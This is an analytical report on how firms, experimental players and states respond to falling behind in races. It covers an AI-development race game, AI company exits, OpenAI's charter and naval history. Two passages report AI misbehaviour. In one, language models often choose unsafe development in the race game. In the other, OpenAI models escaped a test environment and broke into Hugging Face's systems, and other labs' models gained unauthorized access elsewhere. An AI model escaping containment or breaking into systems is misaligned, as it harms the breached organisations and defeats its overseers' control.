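Jonah Berger and Devin Pope reported in 2011 that losing by a little can help a team win. They analysed more than 18,000 professional basketball games in the United States. A team's chance of winning generally rises with its lead at half-time, so a team one point behind should win slightly less than half the time. But these teams won more often than teams one point ahead, and about six percentage points more often than expected. Berger and Pope found a smaller effect in more than 45,000 college games. They also found in experiments that people worked harder after hearing that they were slightly behind.

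The basketball result has not held up well. In a 2023 paper, Bouke Klein Teeselink, Martijn van den Assem and Dennie van Dolder tested for the same effect in basketball, American football, Australian football and rugby. They found it again in professional basketball games from Berger and Pope's original years, but found no significant effect in professional games from other years, in college or women's professional basketball, or in the other three sports. Their combined results did not rule out a small effect but were consistent with none.

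Sport provides better evidence that people slightly behind take more risks. Weightlifters announce the weight they will attempt, which shows how much risk they chose. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero found in 2012 that lifters just behind the leaders took more risk than the leaders or those much further down. This fits the gambling models, in which a long shot is worthwhile only if success would bring the prize within reach.

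### An AI race with real players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied risk-taking in an online game where two participants each played a company racing to develop AI. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, on top of a £2 fee for taking part.

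Only a winner who had made unsafe moves could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules reward a player for being slightly less careful than their rival. In a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins outright and earns about 99 units on average, after allowing for a 10% chance of a setback. If both always choose unsafe, each earns about 7 units on average.

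Domingos and Han's two main preregistered predictions were that participants would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time at both risk levels. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose it 64% of the time.

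The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. The best predictor of an unsafe move was the rival's previous move. Participants who had just played safe had 80% to 90% higher odds of switching to unsafe if their rival had just played unsafe, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 65%. In the type of statistical model that Domingos and Han had registered in advance, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. That model allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, so part of the larger estimate may reflect differences between pairs.

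The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests, because Domingos and Han did not register this analysis in advance and the direction of the effect depended on what had happened in the previous round. The table, calculated from their fullest model, shows how the odds of an unsafe move changed with each extra step of lead.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move per extra step of lead |
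|---|---|
| Both played safe | −26% |
| Participant safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Participant unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both played unsafe | +23% |

Participants who had just played safe were more likely to switch to unsafe development if they were behind, as the paper's title implies. When both players had been safe, this effect was barely significant at the 5% level, and it was not significant when the model left out each participant's first-round choice. Participants who had just played unsafe were more likely to do so again if they were further ahead. Having just played unsafe was the more common situation, since participants chose unsafe more than half the time. In a simpler model that estimated the same effect of position for everyone, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play, but the effect was not clear.

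Falling behind might still encourage people to take risks, but this design could hide the effect. Unsafe moves advance a player, so people who prefer them tend to end up in front. An experimenter could separate the effect of position from that preference by giving players a head start at random, much as Kassab and Xie assigned starting positions in their patent races.

### Language models in the same race

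In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* how seven language models played this game in two-player races, with 60 individual records per model. The table shows how often each model chose unsafe development in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
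| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human participants | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Some of the models responded to danger much more strongly than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was 10%, and almost never when it was 90%. Each model's behaviour was also more uniform than people's. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven typical patterns of play, people's games covered all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. If several companies relied on the same model for strategic advice, they might respond to bad news in the same way.

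The response to falling behind varied with the model and its instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, the pattern described in Domingos and Han's title. When the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the order reversed, to 63% in the lead and 50% in last place. Pham and colleagues point out that unsafe moves put a player in front, so the reversal may not be a response to position. GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe move about 85% of the time in any position, unless the instructions described the executive's attitude to risk.

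That description had a much larger effect than position did. Among the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, changing it from the most cautious version to the most daring raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. In the human data, participants' measured attitude to risk was almost unrelated to how they played.

A model can also make valid moves without keeping track of the race. Pham and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. The larger models may have understood the game, but their choices alone cannot show that they did.

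### From small games to firms and states

The prizes in these experiments were small, but people also gave up little by staying in. A round of sprinting in Kassab and Xie's race cost 20 Canadian cents, and a losing student in Lyon gave up only some reading time. If people would give up a euro or two to avoid looking like quitters, that could explain most of this persistence. A motive that weak would not keep a company in a race that cost $100 million a year, and the schoolboys' races suggest that people set pride aside when finishing requires a larger sacrifice. But pride can also matter more outside the laboratory, where an executive who abandons a project may lose a job and a government may lose an election.

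Executives and officials also spend other people's money. In most of these experiments, participants who carried on spent their own money or effort. Staw's students spent nothing of their own, and they gave the most money to their own earlier choices that had failed. His experiment may resemble a research director's position more closely than the patent-race games do, although the students' careers did not depend on the result.

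Firms and states may be less prone to discouragement than individuals because they consist of many people. *"Success breeds success" or "Pride goes before a fall"?*, a study of teams and individuals in tournaments, cites a theoretical result by Fu and colleagues (2015) that early defeats need not affect later battles between teams. In a best-of-three contest between individuals for a prize of 100, the leader has more at stake in the second battle than the laggard (75 against 25), partly because a laggard who draws level still has to spend resources on the last battle.

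Now suppose that a different member of each team fights each battle, and that everyone on the winning team receives 100. The person fighting the second battle does not pay for the third. Winning the second battle raises the leading team's chance of the prize from one half to certainty, and the trailing team's chance from zero to one half. The win is therefore worth 50 to either member, and both have equal reason to try. A laboratory's researchers may likewise stay motivated when its owners, who pay for every stage, would rather stop.

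Kassab and Xie's participants also behaved more as the theory predicts after they had experienced several races. A drug company that runs dozens of projects has similar chances to learn when to stop, but a state may enter only one or two major weapons races in a generation.

Players in these games could see the exact gap but could not talk to each other, merge or move their money to a better project. Real competitors can usually do at least some of these things, so a losing firm or state has more options than the players did. In the AI game, a setback harmed only the winner, so the results cannot show whether people who are losing would take risks that endangered everyone.

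## What have companies and research projects done after falling behind?

Field studies disagree about whether firms that fall behind innovate more or less than leaders, partly because they measure a lead in different ways. A lead is fairly simple to measure in the hard disk drive industry, where researchers can rank manufacturers by storage density, the amount of data their drives store in a given area. Lerner (1997) studied this industry in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* and found that firms trailing the leader innovated more.

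Lerner's result agrees with work by Jennifer Reinganum in which leaders are reluctant to replace their own products. Suppose the best drive on the market earns its maker 60 and a better one would earn 100 for whoever launched it. The leader would gain only 40 by launching it, while a rival with no sales would gain 100. Wu (2011) explains in *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry* that the incentives can reverse if someone is certain to launch the new drive. If a rival's launch would leave the leader with 10, launching first is worth 90 to the leader. The rival might earn only 70, because it would compete with the leader's old drive.

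Lerner allowed for differences in technological opportunity, access to finance and the turnover of firms, but product cycles can still create a false impression of catching up. If two firms launch drives in alternate years, and each new drive is the best so far, the next launch always comes from the laggard, even though neither firm is reacting to the other. But the pattern Lerner found was weaker where rivalry probably mattered less, as when firms made drives for their own computers. This suggests that competition explains at least part of the result.

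In *Differentiation, Variation and Selection*, Carroll, McKendrick and colleagues followed the world's disk drive makers from 1965 to 1998. They found that the leader in one year was less likely to innovate in the next than the firms just behind it. But firms further back survived longer than would be expected in a winner-takes-all race, and differences in market strategy explained little of this.

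In Wu's data on later years, the leaders seem to have had an advantage. The table shows the average number of gigabytes firms added to their largest drive per quarter between 2005 and 2010, grouped by whether they were below or above the median capacity in the previous quarter.

| Market | Firms below the median | Firms above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computers | 99 | 124 |
| 2.5-inch laptop drives | 40 | 76 |
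| Business servers and storage | 10 | 53 |

To improve by 20%, a firm whose largest drive holds 1,000 gigabytes has to add 200, while a firm at 500 has to add only 100. The leaders may therefore have added more gigabytes without improving faster in percentage terms. The gains also varied widely from quarter to quarter.

The number of disk drive makers fell from ten to three in about a decade. Quantum, IBM, Maxtor and Fujitsu sold their disk drive businesses to competitors between 2001 and 2009. Industry experts told Wu that the firms that left had fallen behind, though not always in capacity: IBM's costs were too high, and Fujitsu's drives had a reputation for being unreliable.

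### How far behind is too far?

Economists often cite *Racing behavior technological evolution in the high-end computer industry* (Khanna, 1995), alongside Lerner, as evidence that laggards try to catch up. But *An empirical study of technological leadership and persistence in product innovation* (Fontana, Moriniello and Vezzulli, 2013) says Khanna found that designers of high-end mainframe computers raced when they competed at the technological frontier. Both descriptions could be right if the firms trying to catch up were only slightly behind. A study of high-end machines also tends to miss firms that fell far enough behind to leave that part of the market.

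Fontana and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Lerner in a study of 265 makers of computer network equipment in the 1990s. The closer a firm was to the technological frontier, the more likely it was to launch another product in the next period. Because network equipment has many features, they located the frontier by estimating how much each feature added to a product's price. They used these estimates to predict a price for each of 1,818 products, and treated the products with the highest predicted prices as the frontier.

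Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as innovation. A leader with a wide range of products can launch many minor variants, which raise its launch count but do little to advance the technology. The type of technology may also matter. In routers, the most complex of the three products Fontana and colleagues studied, a few firms dominated the high end and newcomers entered mainly at the low end. A laggard there could keep launching products without trying to catch the leader.

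Some studies classify firms by their market position instead of their technology. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites work by Dirk Czarnitzki and Kornelius Kraft, who found that challengers had a stronger incentive to innovate than firms defending a position. But a challenger with a small market share may have the better technology, so being a challenger is not quite the same as being behind in a technology race.

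### What happens after a firm loses a patent race?

Patent records can reveal a race that both firms kept secret. American patent applications usually stay confidential for 18 months, so a firm can apply without knowing that a rival has already claimed the same invention. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, used computers to search about 4.2 million documents from patent examinations for pairs of applications in which an examiner had rejected claims in the later one because the earlier one already contained them. They counted a pair as a race if the filing dates were less than 18 months apart.

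In April 2005, Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent on a way of identifying events in the heart. Eight months later, its competitor Pacesetter filed an overlapping application. Pacesetter still received a patent, but the examiner refused some of its claims.

By this definition, 10% to 11% of patents were in a race. The share was almost 16% in computing and about 5% in biotechnology. About a third of the losers abandoned their applications, compared with 12% of the winners. The other losers obtained narrower patents.

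To estimate the effect of losing, Thompson and Kuhn compared firms that had filed patent applications within six months of each other. They reasoned that when the dates were this close, a small accident, such as a lawyer's illness, could decide which firm filed first. Winners and losers looked similar in revenue, staff and research spending. Among these firms, 33% of losers and 18% of winners abandoned their applications.

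Thompson and Kuhn then looked at pairs in which both firms had received a patent. Winners were 11% more likely than losers to do related follow-on work, and they did 14% more of it. Losers' later patents were also less similar to their original application, which suggests that many were inventing around the winner's patent.

The comparison probably understates the effect of losing, because it leaves out the losers that abandoned their applications. But Thompson and Kuhn measured follow-on work by counting how often a firm's later patents cited its earlier one, and citations can reflect a firm's habits or its lawyers' advice as well as its research.

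Thompson and Kuhn also found no effect on a company's total research spending or profits. The 100 companies with the most patents each won about half of their close races, roughly as expected by chance, so their wins and losses largely cancelled out. A large company can give up on one project without changing its overall spending. Krieger's study of drug development likewise found that companies responded to rivals in their decisions about individual projects.

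These results do not show how firms behave when they learn during a race that they are behind. Many of the losers did not know they were in a race until the examiner rejected their claims, when they had already lost. The winner's patent then restricted what they could sell, so they had a legal reason to change direction even if they were not discouraged. The method also misses any firm that dropped out before applying for a patent, so if ε-preemption were common, most of the races it ended would not appear in these records.

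### The Human Genome Project and Celera

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a new company, soon named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome in three years. The publicly funded Human Genome Project had begun in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. The project had far more data than Celera, but Celera had a faster method. It would break the whole genome into fragments, read them and order them by computer, whereas the project mapped large pieces first and then sequenced each one. If Celera's method worked, the company could expect to finish first, which meant the project had fallen behind despite starting eight years earlier.

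The project sped up. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that paid for much of the UK work, increased its funding. In September the project's leaders moved the target date for completion from 2005 to 2003 and promised a working draft by 2001. They later moved the draft up to 2000. Doraszelski notes that the project's pace increased dramatically during 1999.

The project's leaders said the sequence should be freely available, and they released their data daily. Celera planned to sell access to its database and seek patents on some genes. A Celera victory would therefore have been much worse for the project than finishing later without a rival. Research by Heidi Williams, which Wu cites, suggests the leaders were right to worry. Celera's rights over its sequences lasted two years at most, but they led to significantly less research and product development afterwards.

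The race between Celera and the Human Genome Project is more fairly described as a draw, though Doraszelski writes that Celera won. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000 and published them within a day of each other in February 2001. Celera also used the project's public data. The project completed its final version in 2003, on the schedule it had adopted after Celera's challenge.

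New sequencing machines also contributed to the faster pace. They came onto the market at about the same time as Celera's challenge, and both sides bought them from Celera's parent company. The public project would probably have gone faster with these machines even without a rival. But the machines do not explain why the project changed its deadline and promised an early draft within months of Venter's announcement.

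### GlobalFoundries leaves the leading edge

GlobalFoundries makes chips that other companies design. In August 2018 it indefinitely suspended work on its 7-nanometre process, which would have been its most advanced manufacturing technology. Its larger Taiwanese rival TSMC had begun mass production of 7-nanometre chips earlier that year. AMD, one of GlobalFoundries' main customers, announced the same day that TSMC would make its 7-nanometre products.

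GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process for financial reasons, according to Gary Patton, its chief technology officer, who said the work was on schedule. After finishing the process, the company would still have had to spend billions of dollars more on factory capacity and find enough customers to fill it. Tom Caulfield, the new chief executive, said that fewer customers were designing chips for the newest processes. The company planned to invest instead in specialized versions of its existing technology, such as chips for radio communications.

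The financial explanation is plausible, even though a company that abandons a project has a reason to deny that its engineers failed. Even a process that was almost certain to work would not be worth finishing if it attracted too few customers to cover the remaining cost.

GlobalFoundries could leave this race and stay in the industry because cars, phones and industrial equipment still needed chips made with older processes. It made its first annual profit in 2022. IBM had paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over IBM's chip factories and had expected it to supply more advanced chips. IBM sued over the exit in 2021, and the companies settled in January 2025.

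The genome project and GlobalFoundries both faced a faster rival. The project's leaders thought a Celera victory would harm science, whereas GlobalFoundries had a profitable alternative and no comparable reason to stop TSMC from winning. Governments and a charity also funded the project, so it did not have to recover its costs from customers.

A large company may also respond quickly when a small rival has one better product. Doraszelski gives the example of Transmeta, a start-up that introduced a processor with unusually low power consumption in 2000. Intel promised to match it in the first half of 2001 and to move ahead by 2002 or 2003. Intel was behind on power consumption but not in money, factories or customers. Transmeta later switched from selling chips to licensing its technology.

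### AI developers that stopped or changed course

Several AI start-ups have stopped trying to build frontier models, the most capable of their time. In August 2024 Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, licensed its technology to Google in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Its founders and some of its researchers joined Google. Dominic Perella, then interim chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that the company had left the race because training frontier models had become too expensive even for a large start-up.

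Inflection AI left the race although its technology was not far behind. In March 2024 it announced a model that came close to GPT-4, then one of the strongest available. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. It had attracted users to its chatbot but had not found a way to earn enough from them.

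These deals gave the companies a reason to quit that the rule for staying or quitting leaves out. Suppose a start-up expects winnings of 15 from staying in the race and still has to spend 10, so it should stay for an expected gain of 5. If a larger company offers 8 for a licence and the start-up's researchers, the start-up should quit, even though its chance of winning has not changed. Such an exit is therefore weak evidence that a company thought it could not win.

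Germany's Aleph Alpha, which had raised money to build large language models, also shifted in 2024 to software that helps companies and governments use AI. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough to support a business.

Apple licensed a rival's technology for much of its AI. In March 2025 it postponed an improved version of its voice assistant, Siri. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would be the basis for the next generation of Apple's own models. Apple said Google's technology was the most capable foundation. Apple earns most of its money from devices, so it could license a competitor's model and still sell its phones.

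Meta increased its spending after its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers on their release in April 2025. In June it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to help lead a new laboratory. It also offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow to reach superintelligence was the greater risk.

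Llama 4's reception does not explain all of this spending, because Meta said in January 2025, three months before the release, that it would spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year on data centres and other equipment. The hiring campaign and the new laboratory are better evidence that Meta was responding to the setback, because it announced them afterwards and they changed who led the work.

Google and OpenAI have each treated the other's progress as an emergency. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and merged the company's two main AI laboratories the following April. Three years after Google's code red, its Gemini 3 model outperformed OpenAI's models on many tests, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own. He told employees to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including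 advertising. OpenAI responded partly by moving people between projects, which would not show up in a comparison of total spending.

Access to money seems to have mattered at least as much as the technical gap in these cases. Google and Meta could pay for new models out of their advertising profits, while Character.AI had to persuade investors to fund each attempt. These are well-known companies whose decisions attracted press coverage, but smaller developers may stop training models without announcing it, so these cases cannot show what share of AI developers quit after falling behind.

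### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern that a late-stage race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would leave too little time for safety. It committed to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements.

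The promise follows from OpenAI's mission, which the charter describes as ensuring that the technology benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. Under the rule, a safe rival's victory would be worth as much to OpenAI as its own, so the prize, V − L, would be zero and OpenAI would have no reason to race.

OpenAI's April 2026 statement of principles does not repeat the promise. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reports that OpenAI instead expects to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. The new principles also favour spreading control of AI widely. That goal is in some tension with putting OpenAI's staff and computers behind a single leading project, though OpenAI has not given this as a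 reason for leaving the promise out.

OpenAI has not withdrawn the charter. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set conditions for turning OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, OpenAI agreed to publish the charter. The agreement describes the charter as containing the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, found in September 2026 that the charter was still on OpenAI's website with the promise intact.

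The California agreement is less clear about what OpenAI must do beyond publishing the charter. OpenAI's nonprofit parent must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, including a change to the company's mission, but the agreement does not list the charter among them. It also does not specify whether OpenAI must keep publishing the 2018 text or may revise it. Not For Private Gain reads the agreement as requiring the company to adopt the charter's principles, and has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the promise and to explain how it would carry it out.

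### Why the trigger is hard to apply

Even a company that wanted to keep this promise would have trouble deciding when it applied. Suppose OpenAI and a rival each have a discovery rate of 0.4 a year. If OpenAI stopped, the rival would have a 55% chance of success within two years, which is better than even. If OpenAI continued, the rival would have only a 40% chance of succeeding first in that time. The charter does not specify which of these probabilities counts. If both companies had made the same promise and used the first probability, each would have to stop and assist the other.

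OpenAI would also have to estimate the rival's chances from outside. Much of the relevant evidence is secret, and a rival that wanted OpenAI to stop would have reason to exaggerate its progress. OpenAI's view of its own progress matters too, because the promise applies only if the rival is close to succeeding first. In 2026 Altman said he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system that he would call artificial general intelligence. Someone who believed that would probably not think any rival was ahead.

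The words "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" leave even more room for judgement. A company that did not want to stop could point to a safety incident as proof that its rival was not careful enough. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed one such incident, in which its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's incident the most serious.

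Stopping would also cost OpenAI far more now than in 2018, when it was a small nonprofit laboratory. By September 2026 the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion, much of which probably depended on OpenAI continuing to compete. But the California agreement requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security matters. Whether this rule would cover a decision to stop competing is uncertain, because OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety and security matter.

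In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause on its own if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, it would instead delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Version 2 had already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors pressed ahead.

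OpenAI's promise could require it to stop if it is behind, while Anthropic's could require it to slow down if it is ahead. Each promise depends on the company's own view of who is ahead. If each thought it was leading, Anthropic might have to slow down and OpenAI could carry on. If each thought the other was leading, Anthropic could carry on, and OpenAI would have to decide whether Anthropic was safe enough to help.

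## What have states done when they judged a race lost?

A state that falls behind in a weapons race can negotiate limits, move its money to a different kind of force, or attack before the gap grows. It can rarely license its rival's technology or sell itself to a competitor, as a company can. Governments seldom announce that they think they have lost, so historians have to infer it from budgets, minutes and memoirs, and they often disagree about whether a state gave up because it was behind or for some other reason.

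### Germany's naval race with Britain

Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898 under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who never planned to match the British navy. In 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, the historian Dirk Bönker explains that Tirpitz wanted two German capital ships (the largest warships of the time) for every three British ones, which would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. Tirpitz hoped the threat from this fleet would persuade Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power.

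By 1909 there was plenty of evidence that Tirpitz's plan would fail. In 1908 Germany had decided to start building four capital ships a year, and Britain responded with a massive programme of its own and new taxes. Germany found it harder to raise money, partly because rich landowners fought an inheritance tax. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 modern capital ships in service or under construction and Germany had 26, four fewer than Tirpitz's ratio required.

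Bönker writes that clear-headed observers in both countries saw the outcome almost as soon as the race began, but that Germany's naval leaders struggled to admit it until 1914. In June 1912 the Reichstag, Germany's parliament, passed a law that would eventually give the navy 61 capital ships, including older types. Seligmann and Epkenhans (2024) stress in *Tirpitz Triumphant?* that this strength existed only on paper. In *Decay*, a later chapter of the same history, they write that Tirpitz's closest collaborator, Eduard von Capelle, warned almost immediately that there would be no money for further increases.

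The Spectator reported that in February 1913 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee he had no objection to a ratio of 10 German battleships to 16 British ones for the next few years. Winston Churchill, the British navy minister, had proposed this ratio the year before. It was only slightly below Tirpitz's original target of two to three, or 10 to 15, so accepting it was a smaller retreat than it looked. A clearer sign of retreat was that the German government had begun to favour the army in its budgets.

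British scholars have usually taken this shift as evidence that Germany knew it could not win at sea. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Analyzing Germany's Downfall* (2018) instead attributes it to the army's General Staff, which wanted a war on land before Russia finished modernizing its forces and regarded the navy as a drain on men and money. On this account, the army would have taken the money even if the naval race had been closer.

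Both explanations are probably partly right. Critics of the navy were already pointing to Britain's greater wealth soon after 1908, so the army's demands in 1912 cannot account for all the opposition. But the navy's poor prospects alone do not explain why the government spent the money on soldiers.

Britain and Germany also tried to negotiate. Richard Haldane, the British war secretary, visited Berlin in February 1912, but Tirpitz could block any agreement he disliked, and Britain wanted one mainly to keep its clear naval superiority at a lower cost. A leading country that expects to win anyway has little reason to offer its rival much for stopping.

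Bönker argues that Germany's defeat in the naval race fed a panic among German elites about losing the country's place as a world power. He considers that panic a necessary condition for the risks Germany took in July 1914, which led to the First World War.

### Why Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922

In November 1921 the United States proposed that it, Britain and Japan scrap enough ships to bring their capital-ship tonnage to a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan's naval staff wanted seven tons for every ten American ones. Japanese planners believed that an American fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be about 50% larger than Japan's to win. At 10 to 7 the American fleet would be 43% larger, and at the proposed 10 to 6 it would be 67% larger.

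The navy already took about a third of Japan's government spending, and the American economy was far larger than Japan's. Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, concluded that Japan could not fight the United States because it would have to borrow the money, and only the United States could lend enough.

Katō accepted the lower ratio in exchange for a freeze on new fortifications in much of the Pacific, a demand described in another U.S. Naval Institute article. The freeze covered the Philippines and Guam, so the American fleet would have no strongly defended base near Japan. The agreement therefore gave Japan much of the security it had hoped to get from a larger fleet.

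Historians also emphasize that American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would accept 60% if it had to, so the United States had no reason to offer more. But Japan may have overestimated American determination to build. Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships already planned, and the United States might not have built them all.

Many Japanese officers never accepted Katō's reasoning. Katō Kanji, an admiral on the delegation who was not related to its leader, considered the ratio a humiliation. Officers who agreed with him gained control of the navy in the early 1930s. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

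### Why Japan attacked in 1941

In the summer of 1940, after Germany defeated France, Congress approved expanding the American navy by about 70%. *United States Begins Building a Two-Ocean Navy* (Berg and McBride, 2023) describes the start of construction on warships that would dominate both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Japan could not keep up, and its navy forecast that its strength would fall from about 70% of the American fleet's in 1941 to about 30% in 1944.

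Oil made the deadline more urgent. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets. Record writes in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009) that President Franklin Roosevelt meant to let some oil through, but officials who wanted a harder line refused every permit. Roosevelt did not overrule them. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would last only 18 to 24 months at normal rates of use.

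Japan's leaders understood how weak their position was. The navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory before its oil ran out. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, warned two months beforehand against starting a war with so little chance of success. *Japanese Strategy in the First Phase of the Pacific War*, a paper from Japan's defence research institute, argues that nobody could have drawn up a reasonable plan for fighting the United States and Britain.

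Japan's leaders went to war with the United States in 1941 partly because they expected their chances to get worse. Morton reports in *Japan's Decision for War* that the army and navy thought American naval superiority and reinforcements in the Philippines would make their war plan extremely hazardous, if not impossible, by March 1942. They planned to cripple the US Pacific fleet, seize the oil and rubber of South-East Asia, and hold out behind a ring of island bases until the United States, which they did not expect to conquer, agreed to a settlement.

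A closing window can favour an early attack. Suppose a state values winning a war at 100, losing it at −100 and submitting to its rival at −60. Its chance of winning is 25% if it attacks now and 10% if it waits a year.

- Attacking now is worth −50 on average, which is bad but better than submitting.
- Attacking in a year would be worth −80, so by then the state should submit.
- If the rival offered a settlement worth −40, the state should accept it instead of attacking now.

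In this example, the state attacks because it learns that its rival will soon be much stronger. The same news would reassure the state if it expected the rival to treat it well.

Historians disagree about how reasonable Japan's decision was. The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison called it strategic imbecility. Record argues that Japan's leaders had to choose between economic ruin and giving up their empire in China, and that they were too proud to give up the empire. The United States wanted Japanese troops out of China and Indochina. Japanese leaders feared that if they agreed, the United States would use Japan's dependence on American oil to demand that Japan give up Manchuria and Korea next.

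Record compares Japan's choice with Britain's decision to fight on in 1940, when it had no way to defeat Germany either and could only hope that the United States and the Soviet Union would join the war. Britain survived because Germany then attacked the Soviet Union and Japan attacked the United States. The comparison is a reason not to judge a desperate decision by its result, though it is imperfect because Japan chose to start a war and Britain was already in one.

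Japan had options besides submission and war with the United States. On 30 November 1941 Konoe Fumimaro, a former prime minister, asked why Japan could not manage without American trade and stay at peace. The prime minister, Tōjō Hideki, replied that this would lead to gradual impoverishment. Morton thinks Japan's greatest error may have been attacking American territory at all, since Congress might not have declared war if Japan had attacked only British and Dutch colonies. In a February 1941 poll, only 39% of Americans supported risking war to keep Japan out of the Dutch East Indies and Singapore.

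Domestic politics also limited Japan's options. At a decisive meeting in October, the navy minister would not say whether Japan should keep negotiating, and Tōjō, then the war minister, refused to withdraw troops from China, where the army had been fighting for four years. The navy had justified its budget for decades by preparing to fight the United States, so its leaders would have found it awkward to admit that they could not win.

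American officers also worried that delay would hurt them. Time's *Naval Problem of the Orient*, written while Germany was bombing Britain, reported that the American fleet in the Pacific was at least 15% stronger than Japan's but that this margin would become dangerously thin within two years. Some naval officers therefore preferred to fight Japan soon. The two sides were considering different dates and different ships, and each concluded that waiting would help the other.

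### Germany's decision not to build an atomic bomb

Germany's decision on the atomic bomb is an imperfect example, because its scientists did not know they were behind. They began studying uranium for the army in 1939. In the winter of 1941–42, after the German advance stalled outside Moscow, the army reviewed research that might not help it soon.

A German army report in February 1942 concluded that an atomic bomb was possible and would need 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive material. But nobody expected to produce this in time to affect the war, and the army handed most of the research to civilian bodies. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg and several colleagues met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer recalled that they asked for surprisingly little money and gave him the impression that a bomb would take years. Germany continued a small project to build a nuclear reactor.

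Historians have offered three main explanations:

- **Priorities.** Mark Walker argues that officials made a sensible judgement about what German industry could deliver before the war ended.
- **Reluctance.** Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg did not want Hitler to have a bomb and discouraged the government from trying.
- **Error.** Paul Lawrence Rose argues that Heisenberg misunderstood the physics and thought a bomb would need tons of uranium.

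Walker's explanation fits the evidence best. The army's estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms was roughly right, so a large error in that figure cannot explain Speer's decision. Heisenberg also told officials in February 1942 that a reactor could produce a powerful explosive, which he would have been unlikely to say if he wanted them to lose interest. The decision would make sense even if Heisenberg had been both competent and willing.

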